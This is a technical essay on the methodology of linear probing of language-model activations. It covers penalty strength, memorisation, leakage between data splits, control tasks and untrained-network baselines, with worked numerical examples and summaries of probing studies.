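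If each of the 4,000 weak directions had a variance of 0.001, the penalty for the same logits would be about 3,650 nats, and the probe would not produce them. It could still memorise the labels with less confidence, because logits of ±0.9 would raise the log-likelihood by 352 nats for a penalty of 118. Whitening the activations, with a covariance matrix estimated from plenty of unlabelled text, would make all the variances equal again and bring the penalty for the original logits back to about 4 nats.

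The penalty makes it hard for a probe to memorise arbitrary labels for statements that the network represents almost identically. If two activations are only 1 unit apart and have opposite labels, giving them logits of 5 and −5 requires a weight vector with a length of at least 10. That adds 50 nats to the penalty and improves the log-likelihood by less than 1.4 nats. But two activations in the Gaussian example are typically about 90 units apart, so a regularised probe can still memorise arbitrary labels for statements whose activations are far apart. Gao and colleagues' finding that labelled activations are often nearly separable is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many random labellings of the same activations would also be separable.

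### What held-out accuracy excludes

If a probe scores well above chance on truly new statements, that rules out its having only memorised labels assigned by coin toss. This holds however many weights the probe has, because the coin tosses for new statements are independent of everything it learned.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a related check, which shuffles the labels among the training examples, refits the probe and scores it on test examples with their correct labels. A good score would reveal a mistake in the experiment. A bad score adds little to an ordinary held-out test, since a probe with unlimited capacity to memorise would also fail. Shuffling labels one example at a time breaks any link between a city and its usual label, so the check also can't detect a probe that has learned one answer per city.

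Suppose instead that the researcher tosses one coin for each of 200 cities and uses the result to label all ten statements about that city. If she splits the statements at random into training and test sets, a probe that can tell the cities apart needs to learn only 200 labels to score close to 100% on the test set. In her real data, if 80% of the statements about each city share a label, learning each city's more common label will score 80%. Keeping all the statements about a city in the same set reduces both scores to about 50%, provided the labels are balanced and the probe has no other way to predict them.

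Duplicates have the same effect on a smaller scale. If 10% of the test statements also occur in the training set, a probe that has only memorised will score 55%. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because a probe can also give a paraphrase the label it memorised for the original. In the Gaussian example, the probe gives a new activation the same random label as a training activation almost every time if their correlation is 0.9, and about 84% of the time if it is 0.5. Paraphrases such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is located in France" should therefore go into the same split.

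Templates can leak labels too. If the researcher wrote most of her true statements as "X is in Y" and most of her false ones as "X is located in Y", the wording would predict the label in every random split. She can prevent this by writing each statement in every template, so the wording is unrelated to truth. Holding out a template is a separate test of whether the probe works on unfamiliar wording.

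### Splitting by type and by source

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word. They put each word in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and did the same with tokens for probes on single tokens. They argue that this split makes memorisation structurally impossible, so they did not run control tasks, which measure how well a probe learns randomly assigned labels.

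This rules out a probe that has memorised a count for each whole word, but not one that has learned about pieces of words, because "distribution" and "redistribution" are different words that share most of their letters. Datta and colleagues' split by token is stricter in this respect. They also argue that a single linear layer has the lowest possible capacity to memorise, but by Cover's formula this capacity can still be thousands of labels. They used every template for every word, so the probe could not infer the count from the wording, but they don't describe a test on unfamiliar templates.

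A split by source holds out a whole category of data from training. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) trains a probe to detect invented authors in citations, then applies it to titles, venues, years and DOIs. It interprets a high AUROC on these other fields as a sign of a shared representation of fabrication, and an AUROC near 0.5 as a sign that each field has its own. A high score would be good evidence that the probe had not just memorised author names, but a low score is harder to interpret, because a probe that had only memorised names would also fail on titles. Distinguishing memorisation from separate representations would require testing the probe on authors it was not trained on.

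Using the test set to choose a layer inflates the reported accuracy, even if the researcher split the data carefully. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which carries information about the label, and she scores one probe per layer on 200 test statements. Each accuracy will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 32 will score about 57% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is usually smaller. She can avoid it by choosing the layer and the penalty on a validation set, then scoring only the selected probe on the test set. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether a model will succeed at a task, follows this procedure and evaluates the selected probe on the test set once.

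Related test examples can also change the chance baseline. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether probes could identify the path a language model had not chosen, using pairs of symbolic worlds with opposite correct answers. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time. But a probe that always gives opposite answers within a pair gets either both right or both wrong, so it can get both right 50% of the time without any information about the correct answers. Sion noticed this in simulations, switched to scoring each world separately against a 50% baseline, and treated each family of related worlds as one unit in the significance test. The probe scored 52.1% over 141 families, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.18).

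### How much does a probe depend on particular examples?

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted linear probes for two concepts: snakes, and sharp transitions between fine and coarse detail. They then estimated how much each of the network's training images had contributed to the probes' predictions. When they removed the 10,000 most important images and retrained the networks, new probes were just as accurate.

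This suggests that the networks learned the concepts from many images rather than a few special ones. It is much weaker evidence about whether the probes memorised their labels, because Konz and colleagues removed images only from the networks' training data and kept the probes' own labelled examples the same. Their validation sets were also small, with 170 images for snakes and only 20 for the other concept, so each image in the smaller set counts for 5 percentage points.

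A more direct test is to remove a labelled example from the probe's training set, refit the probe and see how it classifies that example. For the 1,000 coin tosses, the example's logit would go from 6.2 on the correct side to a random value centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If the probe relied on a strong feature shared by all the statements, removing one statement would leave its logit almost unchanged. To detect a probe that has memorised an answer for each city, the researcher has to remove all of a city's statements at once.

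## How does the strength of the penalty change the direction found?

Changing the penalty strength λ changes the probe's direction as well as the length of its weight vector. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. As λ shrinks, it approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, if the training data are linearly separable. A stronger penalty makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual statements, but can also make the probe rely more on something that correlates with truth.

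### A very strong penalty gives the difference in means

Write each label as y = +1 for true and −1 for false. Setting the gradient of the penalised loss to zero gives a condition that every fitted probe satisfies:

λw = (1/n) Σ yᵢ eᵢ xᵢ

Here eᵢ is the probability the probe assigns to the wrong label for statement i. The weight vector is therefore a sum of the training activations in which statements with larger eᵢ count more.

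When λ is very large, the weights are close to zero and the probe gives every statement nearly the same probability. If half the statements are true, that probability is 1/2, so every eᵢ is about 1/2 and

w ≈ (μ₁ − μ₀)/(4λ)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the true and false statements. If a share ρ of the statements is true, the unpenalised constant b adjusts so that the probability is ρ. The factor 1/4 then becomes ρ(1 − ρ), but the direction is still the difference in means. Researchers often compute this direction straight from the two averages, without fitting a classifier, and call the result a mass-mean probe.

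The direction the probe approaches as the penalty grows depends on the coordinates. With standardised activations, the researcher divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting, then divides its weight by the same standard deviation to convert back. Each original coordinate's weight is then proportional to its mean difference divided by its variance. Whitening the activations before fitting and converting the weights back gives the linear discriminant direction, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which the generative probe with two Gaussian clouds also uses.

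Ordinary probes rarely get near this limit. A truth feature at ±10 produces a weight of about 5/λ and logits of about ±50/λ, so the logits are small enough for the approximation to hold only when λ is in the hundreds. With 2,000 statements, λ = 100 means C = 0.000005, far below the smallest C that Gao and colleagues tried.

### A very weak penalty gives the widest gap

The margin of a separating direction is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that, on separable data, the direction of the penalised logistic probe approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty strength λ goes to zero.

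Suppose one direction has a margin of 1 and another has a margin of 0.9, and both weight vectors have length t. The logistic loss at a large logit z is about e^(−z). Over n statements, the total loss along the wider direction is at most about n·e^(−t), while a single statement contributes about e^(−0.9t) along the narrower one. The wider direction has the lower loss once e^(0.1t) exceeds n, which for 2,000 statements means t > 76. As the penalty strength λ goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, so the direction with the wider margin eventually has the lower loss. This argument depends on the loss shrinking exponentially. Rosset and colleagues note that losses such as 1/z don't guarantee the widest margin, and neither does linear discriminant analysis.

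Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step that lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that it also converges to the maximum-margin direction without any penalty. Each step adds a multiple of Σ yᵢeᵢxᵢ to the weights. If the weights start at zero and the classes are balanced, the first step points along the difference in means. As the logits grow, the errors eᵢ shrink exponentially, and the statements closest to the boundary come to dominate the sum. Increasing the number of training steps thus has much the same effect as increasing 1/λ.

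Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is extremely slow. After t steps the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the distance between the probe's direction and the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The direction of an unpenalised probe therefore depends on when training stopped. It also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam don't share gradient descent's bias toward the maximum margin. A smaller problem is that if the software treats the constant b as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, gradient descent finds the widest margin in the enlarged space, which generally differs from the one for the activations themselves.

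### A weak concept and a strong correlate

A two-coordinate example shows how changing the probe's direction can affect its predictions. The first coordinate is the concept and equals 0.5y, so its sign always matches the label but its magnitude is small. The second is a correlate twice as large, which equals y for 90% of the statements and −y for the other 10%. The classes are balanced, and b is zero by symmetry. If the probe has weight u on the concept and v on the correlate, its logit in favour of the correct label is 0.5u + v for an ordinary statement and 0.5u − v for an exception.

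Under a very strong penalty, the weights are proportional to the differences in class means, which are 1 for the concept and 1.6 for the correlate. The correlate's difference is 1.6 because the exceptions pull its class means in from ±1 to ±0.8. With these weights, the probe misclassifies the exceptions. At the other extreme, the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which ignores the correlate. Solving for the weights in between gives the following values.

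| λ | Weight on concept | Weight on correlate | Angle from concept | Probability of correct label for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 56° | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 42° | 0.39 |
| 0.029 | 2.28 | 1.14 | 27° | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 3.75 | 1.12 | 17° | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 7.35 | 1.06 | 8° | 0.93 |
| 0.00001 | 15.2 | 1.06 | 4° | 0.999 |

The probe gets all the statements right when λ is below about 0.029, and 90% of them when it is above. At the threshold, the exceptions have a logit of exactly zero, so u = 2v and each exception has an error of 1/2. The gradient conditions for the two weights then give an error of 0.0926 for ordinary statements, and hence a logit of ln(0.9074/0.0926) = 2.28. Therefore v = 1.14, and λ = (0.9 × 0.0926 − 0.1 × 0.5)/1.14 ≈ 0.029.

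With 2,000 statements, the threshold of λ = 0.029 corresponds to C = 0.017, so the default penalty (C = 1, or λ = 0.0005) is weak enough, but C = 0.01 is too strong. The threshold falls as exceptions get rarer. If 1% of the statements are exceptions, it is λ = 0.0014. If only two of the 2,000 are exceptions, it is about 0.00009, and even the default penalty is too strong.

Once λ is below 0.1, reducing it further hardly changes the weight on the correlate, but the weight on the concept keeps growing because only the concept can raise the logits of the exceptions. This growth is slow, so reducing λ from 0.001 to 0.00001 only halves the remaining angle between the probe's direction and the concept's.

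Suppose the training set has no exceptions, like the earlier one in which familiar pairings always matched truth. Every activation is y times (0.5, 1), so the weights are proportional to (0.5, 1) at every λ. When the correlate reverses, the logit for the correct label is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.75, so the probe fails on every such statement, whatever the value of λ. The probe still scores 100% on a held-out set drawn from the same source as the training data, so testing on that set can't reveal the problem.

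A weak penalty does well in this example partly because I gave the concept coordinate no noise. Maximum-margin probes generally use correlates as well as the concept. The strong penalty makes the probe misclassify the exceptions only because the correlate is the larger signal. If the concept were at ±2, the probe would classify them correctly at every λ.

### Getting the exceptions right by memorising them

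A probe with thousands of coordinates can also get its training exceptions right without any access to the concept. We can show this by removing the concept coordinate, keeping the correlate, and giving each of the 2,000 statements its own direction of length 20, perpendicular to all the others. These directions are a crude model of whatever makes each statement's activation unique.

The gradient condition implies that a private direction adds 20²eᵢ/(2,000λ) = 0.2eᵢ/λ to its own statement's logit. Under a strong penalty, this isn't enough to overcome the correlate, so the probe misclassifies the exceptions. Below λ ≈ 0.083, it is enough, and the probe classifies every training statement correctly. The probe still misclassifies new exceptions because it has put no weight on their private directions. Held-out accuracy is 90% at every λ.

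Reducing the penalty can raise training accuracy from 90% to 100% whether the probe is starting to use the concept or starting to memorise. The researcher can tell which is happening by testing the probe on exceptions she kept out of training, such as her negated statements. A stronger penalty prevents memorising, but it risks suppressing a weak concept in favour of a strong correlate.

### When does a very strong penalty predict best?

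A very strong penalty brings the probe close to a generative classifier, so comparisons of discriminative and generative classifiers help show when a strong penalty is a good idea. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the coordinates as independent within each class. If each coordinate has the same variance in both classes, naive Bayes weights it by the difference between its class means divided by that variance. A heavily penalised probe on standardised activations has almost the same weights, but standardising uses the variance over both classes together.

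Ng and Jordan found that logistic regression has the lower error when training data are unlimited, but that naive Bayes may approach its own, higher limit much faster. The number of examples naive Bayes needs grows with the logarithm of the number of coordinates, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. Probing often involves fewer labelled statements than coordinates, so naive Bayes can easily beat logistic regression, which makes weaker assumptions, even when the assumptions of naive Bayes are wrong. However, naive Bayes can't allow for redundancy, so if a hundred coordinates all carry the familiarity of a pairing, it counts the same evidence a hundred times.

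*The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact error of penalised classifiers on two round Gaussian clouds with equal spread, as the number of examples and the number of dimensions go to infinity in a fixed ratio. If the clouds have equal numbers of points, the error falls towards the Bayes-optimal level as the penalty strength λ increases. That level is the lowest any classifier can reach without knowing where the centres are.

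This is because in such data the difference in means is the best direction, and anything else the probe fits is noise. Averaging the activations, each multiplied by its label, does equally well. By their formula, if someone who knew the centres would misclassify 16% of points, the averaging classifier misclassifies 28% when there are half as many examples as dimensions, and 17% when there are ten times as many examples as dimensions.

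When the clouds are unequal in size, the best λ is finite, and a very strong penalty makes the classifier assign every point to the larger cloud. This happens because w·x shrinks towards zero as λ grows, while the unpenalised b still favours the larger class. The direction of w doesn't cause the failure, since the averaging classifier reaches the optimal error again once b has a suitable value. Mignacco and colleagues note that a finite sample behaves as if the clouds were slightly unequal even when they aren't, so they recommend choosing λ by cross-validation instead of making it as large as possible.

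Roundness matters more for probing. Mai, Liao and Couillet (2019) also found the infinite penalty to be best when the coordinates are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. In one of their simulations, two coordinates carry the class signal equally, but one has five times the variance of the other. With the class means at ±1 on both, equal weights misclassify 21% of points even if the means are known perfectly. The linear discriminant gives the noisier coordinate a fifth of the other's weight and misclassifies 14%. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) finds averaging superior for a broader set of covariances, but only when no direction holds too much of the variance. Language-model activations often fail this condition because a few directions hold too much of it.

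*Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) instead studies a teacher–student model, in which the inputs form a single cloud and a hidden linear rule, the teacher, assigns the labels. The best λ for logistic regression falls towards zero as the amount of data grows, and with the best λ, the probe's error is extremely close to Bayes-optimal. The best penalty therefore depends on how the labels relate to the activations. The researcher doesn't know this in advance, so she has to choose λ by validation.

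### What does tuning the penalty achieve on language models?

Gao and colleagues tested RAPTOR, their tuned logistic probe, on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used six datasets, which covered film-review sentiment, hate speech, sarcasm and three kinds of factual or common-sense statement, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

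At the layer with the best validation accuracy, the tuned probe averaged 86.6% on the test data, 3.1 percentage points higher than the probe with the fixed penalty (C = 1). The difference in means did slightly worse than the fixed penalty, at 82.7%. Averaged over all layers, the tuned probe's lead over the difference in means was larger, at 7.2 points. xRFM, a more elaborate nonlinear method, reached 86.4% at the best layer, so its extra complexity did not improve accuracy on average.

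The results vary by dataset in a way that fits the theory, though the averages don't show it. On the dataset called Common, the difference in means, which involves no fitting, beat the fixed penalty, a weak default, in all six models. For the smallest Qwen model, the scores were 68.6% and 65.2%. On sarcasm, the fixed penalty did clearly better in all six. On the cities dataset, where the classes are easy to separate, all three methods scored between about 98% and 100%.

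These comparisons don't isolate the effect of λ. Gao and colleagues computed the difference in means on the raw activations and placed the boundary midway between the two averages, but fitted the logistic probes to standardised activations. Some of the 7.2-point gap may therefore come from the scaling or the position of the boundary.

They also measured how much each direction depended on the particular training sample. In 18 combinations of model and dataset, they refitted the probe 20 times at each layer, each time dropping a random 20% of the labelled data. They compared every pair of directions by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over layers, the median similarity was 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the probe with the fixed penalty, or angles of about 26 and 36 degrees. The tuned probe was more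 stable in 15 of the 18 combinations. The difference in means was even more stable, as one would expect of an average.

Any two of these runs share about 80% of their statements, so a similarity of 0.90 overstates how well two researchers with separate datasets would agree.

### Why can a stable direction still be the wrong one?

Gao and colleagues explain the link between λ and stability with a teacher–student model. They split the learned weight vector into a part along the teacher's direction, with length A, and a part perpendicular to it, with length R. The perpendicular part comes from accidents of the sample. The cosine similarity between the probe and the teacher is A/√(A² + R²). If two probes trained on separate samples have unrelated perpendicular parts, the similarity between them is about

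A²/(A² + R²)

For example, if R is a third of A, two such probes have a similarity of 0.90 and each lies about 18 degrees from the teacher. In this model, λ also affects test accuracy only through A/R, so a penalty that makes the probe more accurate also makes it more stable.

The theory predicts that accuracy depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions. Gao and colleagues tested this on real activations by varying the number of examples in 12 settings, and the predicted accuracies had a median rank correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones. That figure uses the best result over the grid of penalties, so it somewhat overstates how well the theory fits. The test also doesn't show what the teacher's direction represents, because it concerns only the amount of data.

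In the model, the teacher's direction is correct by definition because it generated the labels. Real labels come from a person who judged whether each statement was true. The closest equivalent to the teacher's direction in the activations is the one that best predicts those labels in the kind of data collected, and it can include a correlate of truth. More data of the same kind would reduce R and bring the probe closer to that direction, including any correlate it contains.

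The two-coordinate example without exceptions is an extreme case. Every subset of the training data gives the direction (0.5, 1), so the similarity between runs is 1.00. Yet this direction is 63 degrees from the concept and fails whenever the correlate reverses. Under a very strong penalty, the direction remains almost as stable when 10% of the statements are exceptions. Dropping 400 of 2,000 statements at random typically changes the share of exceptions by about a third of a percentage point, which turns the difference in means by a fraction of a degree. The direction that relies most on the correlate is also extremely stable, because nearly every statement shares that strong signal.

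Gao and colleagues then used their directions for steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to a model's activations as it runs. In all eight tests, covering four datasets, the activations always reached the target, but the target was a probability that the probe computed. Adding w to an activation always raises w·x, so (0.5, 1) would also have passed. In a separate test on neutral film prompts, a language model judged the steered model's text. Among the valid outputs, RAPTOR's directions controlled sentiment better than those of GCS, a rival method based on averaging. This is better evidence that the direction affects sentiment, but a direction that mixes sentiment with a correlate could produce the same result.

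## What do control tasks and untrained networks show?

If the same cities appear in the training and test statements, held-out accuracy can't distinguish a probe that reads truth from one that has learned an answer for each city. Researchers use two baselines to find out how much of a score the probe could achieve by itself. They either replace the labels with random ones, which is called a control task, or keep the original labels and train the probe on an untrained copy of the network. Both baselines help detect memorising, but a probe that reads a correlate of truth can pass both.

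### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses part-of-speech tagging as its main example. In this task, a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word one random tag, so if "ran" drew the adjective tag, it was labeled an adjective in every sentence. They drew the tags in proportion to how often the real ones occur, so both tasks had a similar mix of labels.

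The network can't have encoded these tags, so the probe has to learn each word's tag separately and identify the word from its activation. Because each word keeps the same tag in new sentences, a probe that has memorised the tags also scores well on held-out text. Its highest possible score is the share of held-out words that also occurred in training, plus whatever it gains by guessing the rest.

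Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using about 40,000 sentences. The table shows the probes' accuracy on the real tags and on the random tags, and the difference between the two, called selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
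| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All five probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger nonlinear ones can also learn almost any tag for almost any word. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on what it can learn as well as on the activations it is given.

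Word identity alone could account for most of the linear probe's 97.2% accuracy. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that giving each word its most common tag gets 89.9% right on the same collection of newspaper text. A selectivity of 26.0 therefore doesn't mean that 26 points of the accuracy came from the network, because the control task measures how well a probe can learn arbitrary tags, and real tags are not arbitrary.

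### Which kinds of regularisation help?

Hewitt and Liang found three ways to make nonlinear probes more selective, though none worked over a broad range of settings. One was to shrink the hidden layer, so that the probe must compress each activation into a few numbers before choosing a tag. Another was to train on fewer sentences, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of random tags. Training on fewer sentences worked for tagging, but it greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edge prediction, a harder task in which the probe finds the word that each word grammatically depends on.

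The third was weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, at a suitable strength. For dependency edges, the control task attaches each word to itself, the first word or the last word, by a rule chosen at random for that word. Without weight decay, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real edges and 93.0% on the random ones. With a weight decay of 0.1, it scored 90.5% and 84.3%, so its selectivity rose from −0.7 to 6.2.

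Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time. It made the linear probe more selective but did not reliably do so for nonlinear probes. Stopping training early made little difference for tagging but made nonlinear probes more selective when predicting dependency edges.

Researchers often choose the amount of regularisation by checking that held-out accuracy is close to training accuracy. Hewitt and Liang warn that this isn't enough to make a probe selective. Most words in the held-out sentences also occur in training, so a probe that memorises each word's tag can score well on both. The 92.8% in the table, for example, is a held-out score.

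Choosing λ by validation accuracy has the same problem. If the validation statements mention the same cities as the training statements, the search can select a penalty that lets the probe learn an answer for each city. The researcher can fix this by validating on cities that aren't in the training statements.

### Should a probe be as powerful as possible?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject restricting the probe. They treat probing as a way to measure how much information the activations carry about a label. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on that information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend using the best probe available, however complex. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it.

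Pimentel and colleagues also object to how control tasks are built. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task gives it the same tag in all of them. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with no trained weights. Choosing probes for high selectivity also favours those that are bad at memorising, and they ask why memorising should count against a probe when learning words is part of knowing a language.

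The answer to that last question depends on whether the network or the probe memorised the facts about words. If the network did, that is a discovery about the network, but if the probe did, it learned them from the researcher's labels.

The argument for using the most powerful probe is harder to dismiss, but it makes the question of whether activations carry the information almost trivial. Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, provided that every word in every context has a different activation. By the same reasoning, even an untrained network carries as much information about a statement's truth as the text does, if it gives different statements different activations. A perfect probe could use those activations to classify statements about geography as true or false, but the probe itself would supply the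 geographical facts.

Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that we can learn only about language from perfect probes. They recommend future work on how easily a probe can extract information. They also grant that simple probes may show whether information is in a form that later parts of a system can use. The researcher's question about truth is much closer to this one, which gives her a reason to restrict the probe after all.

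Their experiments illustrate the difference between how much information a representation contains and how easily a probe can extract it. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT's activations and to 0.39 with fastText's vectors. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages they tested. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText.

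Under the paper's own assumptions, BERT can't carry less information than fastText, because its activation determines the word and the word determines the fastText vector. The estimates ranked BERT below fastText because, with limited training data, even the best of 50 deep probes couldn't extract all the information in BERT's activations. FastText is still a useful baseline because it shows how well a probe can predict the real tags without context, which random tags can't show.

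### Control accuracy also depends on the network

A control task is supposed to measure what the probe can learn by itself, but the result also depends on how easily the probe can identify each word from the activations. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, which suggests that the first represents parts of speech slightly better. But its accuracy on random tags fell further, from 71.2% to 65.2%, so its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, rose from 26.0 to 31.4. They suggested that the probe does well on the first layer partly because word identity is easier to read there.

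Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a larger effect in GPT-2. They tested a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and a prompting method on both the trained model and a copy with randomly reset weights. The prompting method adds trained vectors to the start of the input and reads the tag from the model's next-token prediction.

| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Reset: real tags | Reset: random tags |
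|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity on the trained model, but the best by performance on the reset model, because there it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%). All three methods learned the random tags less well on the reset model, so Li and colleagues conclude that the probe alone can't account for control accuracy.

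This makes it risky to compare selectivity across networks or layers. Comparing two probes that read the same activations is safer, because both have the same information available. Prompting doesn't fit that comparison, because the added vectors change the activations and the whole network helps to produce the answer. The comparison between the linear and nonlinear probes is also imperfect, because the linear probe read only the last layer, while the nonlinear one read a weighted mixture of layers.

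Selectivity also depends on how many random labels the probe has to learn. The linear probe was selective on tagging partly because the vocabulary needed more random tags than the probe could store. If the researcher has only 200 cities and an activation with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can almost certainly fit any random labelling of the cities. Its control accuracy would be close to 100%, and selectivity would be close to zero or negative, even if the probe trained on the real labels read a truth feature. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the probe memorised its labels, only that the researcher hasn't ruled it out.

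### Tasks that have no suitable control

A control task needs a unit that appears in both the training and test sets, such as a word or a city. Datta and colleagues argue that control tasks don't apply to their letter-counting probes because no word occurs in both sets. If they gave each word a random count, the probe would score at chance on the test words however well it had memorised the training words. Selectivity would then equal accuracy on the real task minus chance, which they could calculate without running the control.

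They add that a probe can't work out a word's number of letters from the token's identity alone, because a token's index in the vocabulary doesn't contain its spelling. But pieces of words recur, so a probe could learn letter counts from them. A control for this would have to assign random values to the pieces and derive each word's label from those values.

### The same probe on an untrained network

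Zhang and Bowman studied LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time while updating an internal state. They trained some on language modelling, translation and other tasks, and left others with random weights. They then fitted a classifier with one hidden layer to each network's activations. The table compares the first layer of an untrained network with the best trained one, for classifiers fitted on different amounts of labelled data.

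| Labelled data used | Untrained network | Best trained network | Most common tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

With all the data, the untrained network is only 3.3 points behind, although it has learned nothing about grammar. Zhang and Bowman suspected that its activations preserved the identities of nearby words, so the classifier could memorise which combinations of words went with which tags. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a single activation. The untrained networks did better than every trained one.

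The results with less data support the same explanation. A classifier that relies on memorised combinations needs to see many of them, and with 1% of the data, the classifier on the untrained network did worse than the table of common tags. The classifier on the trained network lost only about two points. The two classifiers were probably getting their answers in different ways, so the gap of 3.3 points understates what training added.

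Random networks can help a probe even when the probe doesn't memorise. Each layer computes many random nonlinear combinations of its input, and a linear probe can pick out the useful ones. *Reservoir computing*, an older approach that Zhang and Bowman mention, uses this effect deliberately by keeping a random network fixed and training only the classifier on top of it. The same effect may be why random layers improved digit recognition in Alain and Bengio's experiment.

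Hewitt and Liang combined the two baselines by running an untrained LSTM on ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe's accuracy was only slightly higher on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the untrained network (96.3%), but its selectivity was much higher (31.4 compared with 20.6). They argued that the probe on ELMo must therefore have relied less on word identity and more on something the network had learned. This inference is plausible but indirect, because learning random tags isn't the same as using word identity to predict real ones.

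### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with a BERT model with random weights. A simple probe on the model's activations predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance.

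The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading, because the salmon had no information about the photographs, whereas a random BERT still gives "awful" and "superb" different activations. A probe can learn from the labels which words tend to occur in negative reviews and apply that to new reviews, so its score needn't be due to chance. It would still be a mistake to claim that the network computes sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise lists a mismatch between measurement and claim as a separate problem from random error.

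The paper proposes a more demanding comparison than chance. A researcher repeats the whole analysis on several networks with the same architecture but random weights, then checks whether the trained network's result stands out. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21. The paper reports that this test eliminates some false discoveries from probing and makes the apparent effects much smaller.

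It also suggests other comparisons, including shuffled labels, networks with only one block reset, partly trained networks and randomly rotated activations. Rotation is useless for a linear probe with an L2 penalty on unstandardised activations, because the probe can rotate its weights in the same way, leaving the penalty and every prediction unchanged.

The paper calls beating a randomised network "a low bar". The larger problem it describes is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same activations equally well. For example, if true statements and familiar pairings always coincide in the data, a probe for truth and a probe for familiar pairings can fit equally well.

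### A control for position

A control can target the shortcut that seems most likely in a particular dataset. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They copied an activation from one of these chains into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

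They trained L2-penalised linear probes to predict these labels on 25 tasks, keeping all activations from the same question in one fold. But activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting an activation's position in the chain and predicting the usual success rate there.

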